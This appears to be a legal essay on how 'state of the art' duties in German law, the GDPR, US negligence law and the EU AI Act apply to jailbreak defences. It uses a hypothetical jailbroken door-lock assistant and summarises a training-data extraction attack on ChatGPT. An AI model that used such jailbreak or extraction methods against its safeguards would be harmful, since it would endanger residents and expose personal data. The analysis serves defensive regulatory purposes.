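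Section 3(6) of Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, its main law on industrial emissions, contains the definition that later drafters copied. In the translation Schmitz uses, the state of the art is the stage of development of "advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation" that indicates that a technique is practically suitable for limiting emissions. The German text requires this suitability to appear assured, so a promising result is not enough, though certainty is not required.

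The same translation gives special weight to comparable processes that operators have already run successfully. The current act has moved this point to an annex, which also lists advances in scientific knowledge and the time needed to introduce a better technique. Because the processes need only be comparable, a filter that has worked well on chatbots might count as evidence for a door assistant, provided that the attacks on the two are similar enough.

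The clearest statement of the availability rule comes from machinery law. According to the guide to the EU Machinery Directive, which KAN quotes, a solution is state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means, is generally available on the market and has a reasonable cost. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that kind of machine and on how serious the harm could be. Manufacturers "cannot be expected to implement solutions that are still at the development stage". KAN adds that they must use a better solution as soon as they can get it at a reasonable cost. A new regulation replaces the directive in January 2027, but the guide still shows how engineers have understood the term.

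The NIS2 Directive of 2022 replaced the EU's first network security directive, from 2016. Article 21 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure to reach a level of security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, relevant standards and the cost of implementation. Germany implemented the directive in December 2025 with a rewritten BSI Act. Under section 30, the measures "should" comply with the state of the art, which in German administrative law means they must, except in unusual cases. NIS2 has no separate category for AI providers, although a company that also runs a large cloud service may fall under it.

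The older BSI Act already tied the duty to proof in practice. The explanatory memorandum to Germany's 2015 IT Security Act, which the BSI reproduces, repeats the emissions formula almost word for word. It refers to technical standards and to comparable methods that organisations have tested successfully. BSI's *Implementing the “state of the art”* explains that operators of critical infrastructure had two years to comply after the regulation covering them took effect. They or their trade associations could also write a sector security standard (*branchenspezifischer Sicherheitsstandard*, or B3S) and ask the BSI to confirm that it was suitable.

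These sector standards turn the open phrase "state of the art" into requirements an engineer can check. The BSI describes them as a chance for an industry to use its expertise to define its own state of the art. In France, by contrast, ministerial orders set security rules for the operators, according to Schmitz.

### How TeleTrusT grades a measure

Even with these definitions, someone has to decide whether a particular product is proven in practice. For the guideline of the IT security association TeleTrusT, the association's experts grade each measure on two scales. Slides published by the Austrian events company LSZ (2025) show these as recognition by leading experts and proof in practice, each running from low to high. Measures that are low on both scales are still research, those that are high on both belong to the generally accepted rules, and the state of the art lies between them.

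A defence can score well on one scale and poorly on the other. Experts may admire a defence that no company has run for even a month, or a company may have spent years using a crude filter that experts consider weak. Grading the two scales separately prevents researchers' enthusiasm from being counted as operating experience.

According to TeleTrusT's *“State of the art” in IT security*, the association completes a standard assessment for each measure, publishes it and invites public discussion when it updates the guideline. The association does not present the result as a substitute for legal or technical advice in a particular case. The guideline is not binding, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's note on the June 2025 edition, reports that auditors, buyers and supervisors often refer to it, increasingly in connection with NIS2.

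TeleTrusT aims for a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. That is probably often enough for encryption or password rules, but a jailbreak defence could appear, spread and fail between two editions. TeleTrusT's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025) lists separate working groups on the state of the art and on secure AI, so the association has the people to make quicker assessments.

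### A jailbreak defence from paper to common use

Applied to a new jailbreak defence, the method would give roughly these results:

| Stage | Recognition by experts | Proof in practice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper reports good results | Low | None | Research |
| Other teams repeat the tests and try to break the defence | Rising | Trials only | Possibly state of the art |
| A first provider ships it | Fairly high | A short record | State of the art if the record holds up |
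| Most providers have used it for a long time | High | High | Generally accepted rules |
| A new attack defeats it | Falling | Out of date | No longer adequate |

The second row is the most debatable. Marburger and the justice ministry's drafting manual both accept trials, so a regulator could treat a defence as state of the art before anyone sells it. Under the machinery guide a regulator could not, because the solution has to be generally available on the market. The machinery guide's approach seems better for jailbreak defences, at least for the first few months, because a test on a few models is weak evidence of how a defence will do on others.

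Shipping a defence does not prove that it works, either. Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, examined technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed to judge whether a technology is ready for use. They found that the scale shows whether a technology can go into production, but not how well it does its job. This gap is especially large for security software. They proposed assessing readiness and quality together, and warned that an assessment goes out of date as the technology and its surroundings change.

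Their distinction suits jailbreak filters well, because a filter may be fast, stable and easy to install and still fail when attackers study it. The filter should be judged by how it copes with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of that particular defence. A year without incidents proves little if nobody tried to bypass the filter. A regulator who applied the availability rule sensibly would ask for the results of adaptive attacks before treating the product as the new baseline.

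The same evidence can also lower a measure's grade even when no replacement is ready, which makes the rule difficult to apply.

### Secret defences and single suppliers

Suppose one laboratory has a defence that stops a whole class of jailbreaks, but tells nobody how it works. Its competitors cannot install the defence, and it is not generally available on the market, so they have not breached a duty by doing without it. Mr Justice Burton treated unpublished research on defects in much the same way.

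If the laboratory publishes its results but not its method, its competitors can no longer claim that effective protection is impossible. They would have good reason to look for their own solution, and German law would accept any measure that protects equally well. But a regulator who fined them for not finding one would be punishing them for failing to invent something.

The laboratory's position is less clear. If availability depends only on what the market offers, as Schmitz argues, the laboratory could leave its secret defence out of a cheaper product and still comply. Kumari and colleagues, including Schmitz, read the German emissions and waste acts as taking the individual operator's means into account, which would require the laboratory to use the defence. The second result is preferable because the competitors are excused only by their inability to get the defence, which the laboratory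 already has.

A defence sold only by a rival is easier to judge, because one supplier is enough to make a product available. A provider may not refuse it merely because the money goes to a competitor. But Schmitz suggests that a tool may not be available in the strict sense if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. A demand to read all the buyer's customer conversations would probably be such a term. Most of these laws deal with a high but non-abusive price under cost and proportionality.

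There are also technical reasons a rival can't easily sell the refusal training inside its own model, though it can sell a separate filter that checks inputs and outputs. A provider that hears of such training may have to repeat the work on its own model, and it might not get the same result.

### When no defence is proven

There may be no proven defence for months after a new class of attack appears. The availability rule then seems to require nothing of the provider, which would be alarming if "defence" meant only a better-trained model.

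The statutes are broader than that, because the emissions definition covers "modes of operation" as well as equipment, and the IT Security Act's memorandum contains the same words. Running a product in a more restricted way is a mode of operation. If no safeguard can reliably stop an assistant from obeying a stranger, the provider can still remove its ability to open the door or have a person confirm each command. Engineers have used such restrictions for decades, and it is clear without research on language models that an assistant cannot open a lock it is not connected to.

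This works best where the danger lies in a function that the provider can separate from the rest of the product. It helps much less with a general chatbot whose dangerous output is text, since disabling text would disable the product. The provider would then have to combine imperfect measures. A regulator could fault it for leaving out one that works reasonably well, but not for failing to achieve what nobody can.

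Marburger also argues that the constitutional protection of life and health forbids the state to permit novel technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. This principle is close to the nuclear rule, but it applies to legislators and agencies. A company that sells a lawful product under a middle-level statute does not breach that statute merely because parliament should have chosen the highest level.

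### The objection that the rule rewards idleness

If only proven defences count, providers don't have to install a defence that nobody has developed. Providers that spend nothing on safeguards therefore keep the baseline low for one another, while a provider that invests may raise costs for the whole industry, including itself. A similar concern arose in 1969, when the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting to the conspiracy.

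Sector standards could make this worse. Schmitz observes that trade associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. The criteria they used are not always clear. KAN reminds standards writers that they may not settle for the lowest common denominator when they disagree, but a reminder is a weak safeguard when most of them would save money by ignoring it.

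Supporters of the availability rule can reasonably reply that an industry can keep the baseline down only if everyone holds back, including start-ups, universities and security firms that do not sell AI models. Once one of them brings a working defence to market, the rest must follow, and the legal duty creates demand for it. Schmitz cites the view that a moving standard can encourage innovation for this reason. The Kalkar court's middle level strengthens the reply because it allows a technique to count before the trade has accepted it.

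The reply is convincing for filters and other separate tools, but the objection still has real force for safeguards inside a closed model. Outsiders cannot retrain such a model, and the few companies that can may all prefer to wait. Public money could help, and Marburger argues that the state should give particular weight to technologies that reduce risk when it funds research. For the most dangerous functions, a legislature could go further and apply the highest level, at which a lack of progress keeps the product off the market, so the industry would lose sales by waiting.

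### The door lock under the availability rule

Suppose a security law at the middle level covers the assistant. When the first intruders come on day 100, the proposed defence exists only in a 55-day-old paper. No comparable maker is known to have a track record with it, so the company has not breached its duty by leaving it out.

The company might also have been in breach of the duty from the day of sale. Makers of electronic locks were using codes long before day 0, and a regulator might find that unlocking a front door by voice without a code already fell below the state of the art. In that case, the jailbreak paper would only have made the breach obvious. After publication, the company would also have to explain why it did not at least restrict voice unlocking while it looked for something better.

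By day 150, two of the four comparable makers use the defence, so the baseline has risen by then if the test is market entry. If the test is proof in practice, the baseline rises somewhat later, when the two makers have enough experience to show that the defence withstands real attempts. By day 400 both have used it for at least 250 days, and the company is in breach on either test unless the defence has failed in that time. The company can plead that installing a defence takes time, as the annex to the emissions act would allow, but it has had more than eight months and updates the assistant remotely.

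Installing the defence would not have guaranteed protection, because 5% of the test attacks still got through. If an attack succeeded anyway, a company that had installed the defence by day 400 could have met its security duty and still owe the injured resident compensation under product liability law.

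## The view that each case needs weighing: the GDPR and negligence

A defence can be proven and commercially available but still be a bad purchase for a particular company. Suppose a filter against a new jailbreak class costs every provider the same and wrongly blocks one command in a hundred. A provider whose assistant reads patient records would probably be reckless to go without it, while one whose assistant suggests recipes would be spending a lot of money to prevent very little harm. The door-lock company also has to weigh the wrongly blocked commands, because each one leaves a resident locked out.

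People who favour the weighing rule therefore doubt that any single event can raise the baseline for everyone at once. Publishing an attack makes it more likely that someone will use it, and improving a defence makes protection cheaper or more effective. How much either change matters depends on what the product can do and who might attack it. A court can use the state of the art to identify the measures a company could have chosen, but it must still decide whether that company should have chosen one of them.

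The cost of a fix also varies more for AI models than for ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security researchers, lawyers and officials, explains that removing a weakness from a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and that sometimes nobody can remove it at all. Attacks and fixes also may not carry over from one version of a model to another. Two providers who read the same jailbreak paper may therefore face very different costs, and one may not have the problem. A separate filter avoids some of the expense, since a provider can change it without retraining the main model.

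### What Articles 25 and 32 require

Article 32 of the GDPR covers the security of personal data, and Article 25 covers the design of the whole processing operation. Both articles list the state of the art as only one of the factors a company takes into account, along with cost, context and the risk to people. Germany's BSI Act is stricter on this point, because the measures themselves should normally reach the state of the art.

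The main duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 32 also binds processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, but Article 25 does not. The door-lock company is a controller because it runs the assistant itself. A developer that only sells a model to a hospital may be neither a controller nor a processor. The hospital then has to do the weighing, although it knows much less about the model than the developer does.

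The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, explained the factors in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). It treats the state of the art as current progress in technology that is available in the market. In a footnote, it borrows the three levels from the Kalkar decision and picks the middle one. This much matches the availability rule, but controllers must also know how technology creates new risks for their processing, and the Board warns that a measure that was once adequate may stop being so. A company that read vendors' catalogues but no attack research would therefore meet only part of its duty.

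Cost includes staff time as well as money. A controller need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective. However, the Board treats cost as a factor in deciding how to protect people, not as a reason to leave them unprotected. The chosen measures must keep the processing within the GDPR's principles "independent of cost".

That sets a minimum level of security that the weighing cannot go below. A company may choose the cheaper of two measures that work, but if it can't afford any measure that works, it should not process the data. The minimum cannot be perfect security, because the list of factors to weigh would then be pointless. The Board does not say exactly what the minimum is, and its guidelines do not bind courts. This hardly matters for the door lock, because the company could have required a code.

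Under the guidelines, a company also cannot rely on a standard alone. Standards and best practices are useful for similar risks in similar situations, but the controller must still assess the risk of its own processing and verify that the measures work there. A provider that installed a popular jailbreak filter without testing it on its own assistant would not have done that verification.

### Reassessing after publication

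The duty under Article 25 continues after launch, and Article 32 mentions a process for regularly testing whether security measures are effective. The EDPB concludes that controllers must reassess the level of risk and review their measures, including in systems older than the GDPR. If a processor does the work, the controller must review the processor's operations too.

So even under the weighing rule, publication immediately obliges the company to redo its assessment. The door-lock company should find out soon after day 0 whether the new class of attack opens its own lock. If it does, a break-in has become more likely and the old assessment is out of date, even though nobody has proposed a defence yet. Neither article sets a deadline for the new assessment.

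The Board suggests that controllers can show that their measures work by using measurable indicators, such as the percentages of false positives and false negatives. These indicators apply easily to jailbreak filters, where false negatives are attacks that get through and false positives are residents the filter wrongly blocks.

Some lawyers have read the Board's text as setting a stricter rule. Bird & Bird's note on the 2019 draft, *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, advised that security software with known vulnerabilities would probably not take account of the state of the art. That is sensible advice about an unpatched firewall, but if it were applied literally to language models, any safeguard that researchers had ever got past, however rarely, would fail the standard. The weighing rule would then be close to the knowledge rule. The final guidelines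 say only that a controller "could find" an existing measure no longer adequate, which leaves room to consider how serious the weakness is.

### The hacked tax agency

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that attackers had broken into the national revenue agency's computer system and that personal data on millions of people had appeared on the internet. One of those people sued for compensation because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The Bulgarian court that heard her appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the breach itself proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

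The Court held in Case C-340/21, decided on 14 December 2023, that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inappropriate. According to ICLR's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a law report of the case, the judges reasoned that Articles 24 and 32 require measures intended to avoid breaches, but do not oblige a controller to prevent every one. The GDPR also lets the controller demonstrate that its measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if a single successful attack proved otherwise.

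A national court must first identify the risks of a breach and their possible consequences, and assess how likely and how severe they are. It must then check whether the controller's measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The controller has some discretion, but the court must examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and their practical effect.

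The agency won on the first question but lost on the burden of proof. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, even when the victim sues. A court need not order an expert report in every case, and such a report does not settle the matter by itself. A controller does not escape liability merely because criminals did the damage. In its press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU states that the controller must prove that it is "in no way responsible" for the damage.

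The burden of proof matters a great deal when the technology is this uncertain. If nobody can say with confidence whether the defence in the day-45 paper would have worked on the door assistant, a resident who had to prove that the company should have installed it would probably lose. Under the GDPR, however, the company has to justify its choice, so it needs evidence about its own product. A company that tested the defence on day 60, found that it blocked a fifth of legitimate commands and wrote this down is in a good position to do so. A company that never read the paper may still have had adequate security, but it will have to put together its justification afterwards.

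The company could also try to prove that better security would have made no difference. This is difficult with the door lock's figures, since the defence would have stopped about eleven of every twelve attacks that now succeed.

The Court added that fear of misuse can itself be compensable damage if the fear is well founded and results from an infringement. A resident whose data the intruders copied could therefore claim before anyone misused it, though the company would owe nothing if it proved that its security had been appropriate. The resident's injury claim would not depend on whether the security was appropriate, because it falls under strict liability.

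### Three fines for known weaknesses

Regulators have fined organisations that left a published weakness unfixed. The three decisions below are from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

| Organisation | Weakness published | Fix available | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloucester City Council | April 2014 | April 2014 | July 2014 | £100,000, June 2017 |
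| Equifax Ltd | March 2017 | March 2017 | May to July 2017 | £500,000, September 2018 |
| Tuckers Solicitors | December 2019 | January 2020 | Discovered in August 2020 | £98,000, February 2022 |

Gloucester's weakness was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The council knew about the flaw and meant to install the patch, but overlooked it while outsourcing its IT. An attacker downloaded more than 30,000 emails. Equifax's American parent company, which held data on British customers, failed to patch a flaw in its web software despite a government warning. The ICO fined the British company because it was responsible for those customers' data.

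The ICO decided both cases under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, under which organisations already had to consider technological development and cost. The case of Tuckers, a firm of criminal defence solicitors, came under the GDPR. Tuckers installed a critical patch for its remote-access system in June 2020, five months after the patch was released. In August it discovered that attackers had encrypted its files, and they later published bundles of court documents. The firm's investigators could not confirm that the attackers had used the weakness the patch fixed. The ICO still treated the delay as a failing, along with others such as the lack of a second login factor.

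The Tuckers decision is the most useful of the three for jailbreaks, because the weakness became public about a month before the first patches. The ICO measured the firm's delay from the patch's release, although the vendor had offered a workaround earlier. This fits a weighing approach, because when a weakness is critical and the patch is free, a firm has hardly any reason not to install it.

None of the three organisations had to choose between adopting an unproven fix and leaving a known flaw in place. The decisions show that the baseline can rise within weeks or a few months of publication when a vendor supplies a reliable patch. They are weak evidence about a class of jailbreaks for which the only defence is one proposed in a promising paper.

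Breaches of Articles 25 and 32 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a regulator treats the same failure as a breach of the GDPR's basic security principle in Article 5, the maximum doubles. The regulator weighs the circumstances again when it sets the amount, including how responsible the company was, given the measures it had taken.

### When an attack changes a model's legal status

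Attack research can also determine whether the GDPR applies to a model at all, because the regulation does not cover anonymous information. Many developers train models on text that contains personal data, and some would like to treat the resulting model as anonymous because it consists of numerical parameters and contains no list of names. If it is anonymous, they can store and distribute it without a legal basis under the GDPR. Otherwise, Articles 25 and 32 apply to the model itself.

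In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that regulators should assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account factors such as the cost and time involved, the technology available at the time and technological developments.

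The Board expects developers to test their models against known types of attack, including attempts to establish whether a person's data was in the training set, to make the model reproduce the data, or to reconstruct it. Passing such a test proves resistance only to the attacks that the developer tested, so a pass in January is weak evidence that the model will resist a method published in June.

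*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023), which the Board cites, shows how quickly the evidence can change. It describes a way to make ChatGPT drop its usual conversational behaviour and emit text it had memorised. With about $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data. The training that made the model behave like a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Anyone who had considered the model anonymous because it refused to recite personal details would have had to reassess that conclusion as soon as the paper was published.

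This part of the GDPR is closer to the knowledge rule than Article 32 is. The developer cannot support its claim of anonymity by showing that a defence would have cost too much or did not exist. Some weighing is still needed, because an attack that requires a supercomputer and ten years may not be a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also lets regulators distinguish between a public model, which strangers can attack by unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can reach. An output filter helps against queries, but not against someone who has a copy of the model and can examine its parameters directly.

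Developers must document their tests, and a regulator may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle if the documents do not support the claim of anonymity. A Board opinion is weaker than a court ruling, but national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

### The digital omnibus

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would revise parts of the GDPR but not the two articles that matter most here. iubenda, a vendor of compliance software, lists no proposed changes between Article 22 and Article 33.

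The amendments are also not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament settles its own.

The omnibus could still affect the anonymity question. The Commission proposed saying that data is not necessarily personal merely because it could be used to identify someone. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition of personal data. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes another part of the Commission's proposal, a new Article 41a that provides for implementing acts on the criteria for pseudonymised data and identifiability. If that article survives, regulators could get a written list of criteria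 where they now judge each case, but someone would have to revise the list whenever a new extraction method appeared.

### Radios, barges and the Hand formula

American negligence law reached a similar position through two cases about shipping accidents. Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, wrote both opinions.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not having working radios on its tugs, even though almost no tug company supplied them to its crews. Two of the owner's tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts decide what care requires.

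Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the law can require more. A provider cannot defend itself simply by showing that no competitor had installed a jailbreak defence. Hand's reasoning also depended on the radios being cheap, reasonably reliable and easy to get. He did not require tug owners to develop new technology, so *The T.J. Hooper* gives little support for expecting a provider to have acted on a research paper published last month.

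In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have noticed the leak in time for help to save it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the owner's duty in algebra. If P is the probability of the accident, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of adequate precautions, the owner is negligent when

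B < P × L.

For a safeguard that reduces the risk without removing it, the comparison has to use the reduction. If a defence lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, a company should adopt it when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

The loss includes harm to residents, not just what the company expects to pay. The burden includes any inconvenience the precaution causes. Publishing a jailbreak raises P₀, and publishing a new defence lowers P₁ or B. Either can change the result of the comparison for one company but not for another.

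Judges rarely ask a jury to do this arithmetic. They usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law lists the same factors as the arithmetic: how likely the harm was, how severe it might be and how burdensome the precautions were. The claimant normally has to prove negligence, whereas in the Bulgarian case the burden of proof was on the defendant.

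### "Reasonable security"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, uses much the same test. It can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Since the 2000s, the FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security.

Wyndham, a hotel group whose systems hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009, argued that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the argument. The court reasoned that the statute required companies to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, and that after the second attack at the latest, Wyndham should have suspected that it had weighed these wrongly.

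The repeated attacks matter for jailbreaks too. A company that is unsure how much weight to give a research paper learns a lot from the first real break-in. After day 100, the door-lock company can no longer just guess at the probability of an attack.

State laws often explicitly require "reasonable security". California lets consumers claim a fixed sum, without proving their actual losses, if a company's failure to maintain such security leads to the theft of certain kinds of personal data. A company that weighs risks and safeguards wrongly may therefore owe more, but the provision does not specify which safeguards it needs. Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop recommended that US agencies clarify how weaknesses in AI systems fit into their existing rules.

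### The door lock in figures

Invented figures can illustrate how the weighing rule applies to the two break-ins. Without the new defence, 20 attacks a year succeed across all the company's customers, and each causes €50,000 of harm, for a yearly loss of €1 million. The defence costs €400,000 a year, including the inconvenience of wrongly refused commands. If it cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 5%, it prevents eleven twelfths of the successful attacks and avoids about €917,000 of harm a year.

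On day 100, nobody knows whether the paper's result will hold for this assistant. Suppose that a well-informed engineer would give it a 40% chance, and that the defence is useless if the result doesn't hold. By day 400, two competitors have used the defence for months, and the engineer would put the chance at 90%.

| | Day 100 | Day 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if the defence holds | €917,000 | €917,000 |
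| Chance that it holds | 40% | 90% |
| Expected saving | €367,000 | €825,000 |
| Cost of the defence | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Must the company install it? | No | Yes |

The outcome changes at a chance of about 44%. The outcome here is the same as under the availability rule, but the weighing rule does not excuse a company merely because a defence is unproven, since serious danger can make one worth trying. If each break-in had caused €60,000 of harm, the same defence would have been compulsory on day 100, because the expected saving would have been €440,000.

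The figures depend heavily on facts that a court would have trouble establishing. They assume, for example, that each burglar tries only once. If each burglar can make 20 independent attempts at a door, a defence that stops 95% of attempts still lets in about 64% of burglars. The defence would then avoid only about €360,000 of harm, even if it worked exactly as the paper reported, and the company would not have to buy it. Limiting the number of attempts would be the better precaution.

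A cheap alternative changes the result even more. Suppose that requiring a code costs €100,000 a year in customer support and lost sales and stops 90% of the break-ins. It prevents €900,000 of harm a year, so the company should introduce it as soon as it learns of the attack. Once the code is in place, only €100,000 of yearly harm remains, so the €400,000 defence would cost more than it could save, even on day 400. The company was therefore negligent on both dates, because it had neither the code nor the defence. A claimant's lawyer would do better to argue that the company should have required a code than that it should have adopted the machine-learning defence.

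Weighing each case can leave a smaller company's customers less protected. Suppose a smaller competitor has 8 successful attacks a year, and the defence costs it the same €400,000. The expected saving on day 400 is €330,000, so it need not install the defence, although each of its customers is in as much danger as the larger firm's. The Board's floor could correct this under the GDPR, at least where personal data is at stake. Negligence law has no such floor, though charging by the household for the defence would remove most of the problem.

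### Late judgments and little guidance

Critics of the weighing rule complain that courts and regulators rule too late to guide anybody. The ICO fined Gloucester almost three years after the attack. The Court of Justice ruled on the Bulgarian breach more than four years after it became public, and then sent the case back to the national courts. By the time a judge decides whether the door-lock company should have installed a particular filter, attackers will probably have moved on to other methods and the company to another model. The ruling also depends on the company's own figures, so the next provider can always argue that its case is different.

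The vagueness can even make a regulator's order unenforceable. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The order did not forbid any specific practice, so a court asked to enforce it could not have known what LabMD had to do. An engineer deciding whether to ship a filter has the same difficulty knowing what the standard requires.

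Supporters reply that the company is supposed to weigh the case before any accident, and that it knows its product, customers and costs better than any standards committee. It can also get help from regulators, and Schmitz advises companies to work closely with them in deciding which measures are appropriate. Article 36 of the GDPR requires a company to consult the data protection authority before any processing that would remain highly risky despite its precautions. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, which is quick enough to be useful before a launch but slow for an attack that criminals are already using. Regulators can also publish the minimum they consider reasonable, as California's attorney general did in 2016 with a list of 20 security controls. Some other states give a statutory safe harbour to companies that follow a recognised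 framework.

The reply works for lopsided cases, which are probably the majority. Nobody needed a precedent to see that Gloucester should have installed a free patch, or that a voice assistant with a published weakness should not open a front door without a code. The reply is much less persuasive near the point where liability begins, because no expert can reliably tell a 40% chance from a 45% chance, yet the company owes nothing at one figure and full compensation at the other.

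Society loses little from mistakes near that line, because the defence costs about as much as the harm it avoids, but the same mistakes may be very expensive for the provider. A cautious provider will therefore install a defence somewhat earlier than the formula requires, while a provider that expects never to face a claim will wait.

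## The view that agreed standards should decide: the EU AI Act and its code

A provider that owes nothing at a 40% chance and full compensation at 45% would much rather know in advance what to install. The consensus rule is meant to make this possible, because a provider that follows the current standard or code has met its duty until the text changes.

The first argument for the rule is fairness. A company can obey a requirement only if it knows about it, and it cannot reliably learn its obligations from research papers that contradict one another every month. A standard has a number and a date, and a small company without a research team can hand it to an engineer. It also applies to all competitors at once, so no company loses customers by being the first to adopt safeguards that slow answers or cause more requests to be wrongly refused.

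Supporters also think that a committee judges better than a court. A court hears about one product, after it has failed, from experts paid by the two sides. A committee can compare many products before anyone gets hurt, ask for more tests, and listen to people who attack these systems as well as those who sell them. Even its slowness has some value, because a defence that still works a year after publication has survived many attempts to break it.

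The EU's AI Act relies on agreed standards more heavily than any of the laws discussed so far.

### What the Act requires

*Article 8*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to meet a list of requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". "Generally acknowledged" suggests that a technique counts only once the field as a whole accepts it, which is closer to the lowest German level than to the middle one. The German version of the Act uses the phrase *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines the names of those two levels.

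EU medical device law uses the same English phrase. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for that industry, describes the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. If courts read Article 8 the same way, a single paper describing an attack or a defence would change very little about what the article requires.

If jailbreaks are a cybersecurity problem, as Nolte and colleagues are inclined to think, the requirement that matters most for them is in *Article 15* of the EU AI Act. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. They must keep an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, so passing a test at launch is not enough. But the technical solutions only have to suit the circumstances and the risks,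 and the article sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed.

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the EU as a whole. Their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Providers must also reduce the systemic risks they find and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025.

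None of these articles names a defence. Article 40 leaves the detail to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard's content after the standards bodies publish it, and the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal carries a reference to the standard.

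### The cybersecurity standard is late

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, that has existed since 2021. A draft goes to the national standards bodies for a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote, and normally to a second, formal vote. Three of the standards bear on attacks:

| Standard | Subject | Start of enquiry | Progress |
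|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Draft, with publication listed for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Draft |

The first of them already has its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This took 349 days from the start of its enquiry. The standard covers how a company organises its work, which is a more settled subject than whether a particular jailbreak filter works.

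CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is meant to supply the detail for Article 15's cybersecurity clause. It was due to reach the enquiry stage by 27 August 2025 but did so more than eight months late. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July and sells the draft from €149.80. That price is low for a company, but charging for the text is a little odd when its main merit is to give notice of the law.

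The draft defines direct prompt injection broadly enough to include most jailbreaks. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each main type of attack, such as poisoned training data. The draft is more than fifty pages long and covers threats to generative models, including language models, in one clause of about a page. Later clauses deal with when to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and when a result is acceptable.

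This makes the standard more a procedure for choosing and testing defences than a list of defences to install. A provider that cannot reasonably implement a technique may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The introduction also disclaims any guarantee against all attacks and describes the aim as proportionate mitigation "in line with the state of the art", which repeats the term a provider might consult the standard to clarify.

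A procedure stays current longer than a list of filters, because a new class of jailbreak changes what a provider has to test without making the text obsolete. But a procedure gives providers much less notice of what they must do, and that notice was why people wanted a standard. The door-lock example, in which a harmonised standard names the defence in month 36, therefore makes the consensus rule look rather better than it may be, since the real standard may never name the defence.

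### The postponement

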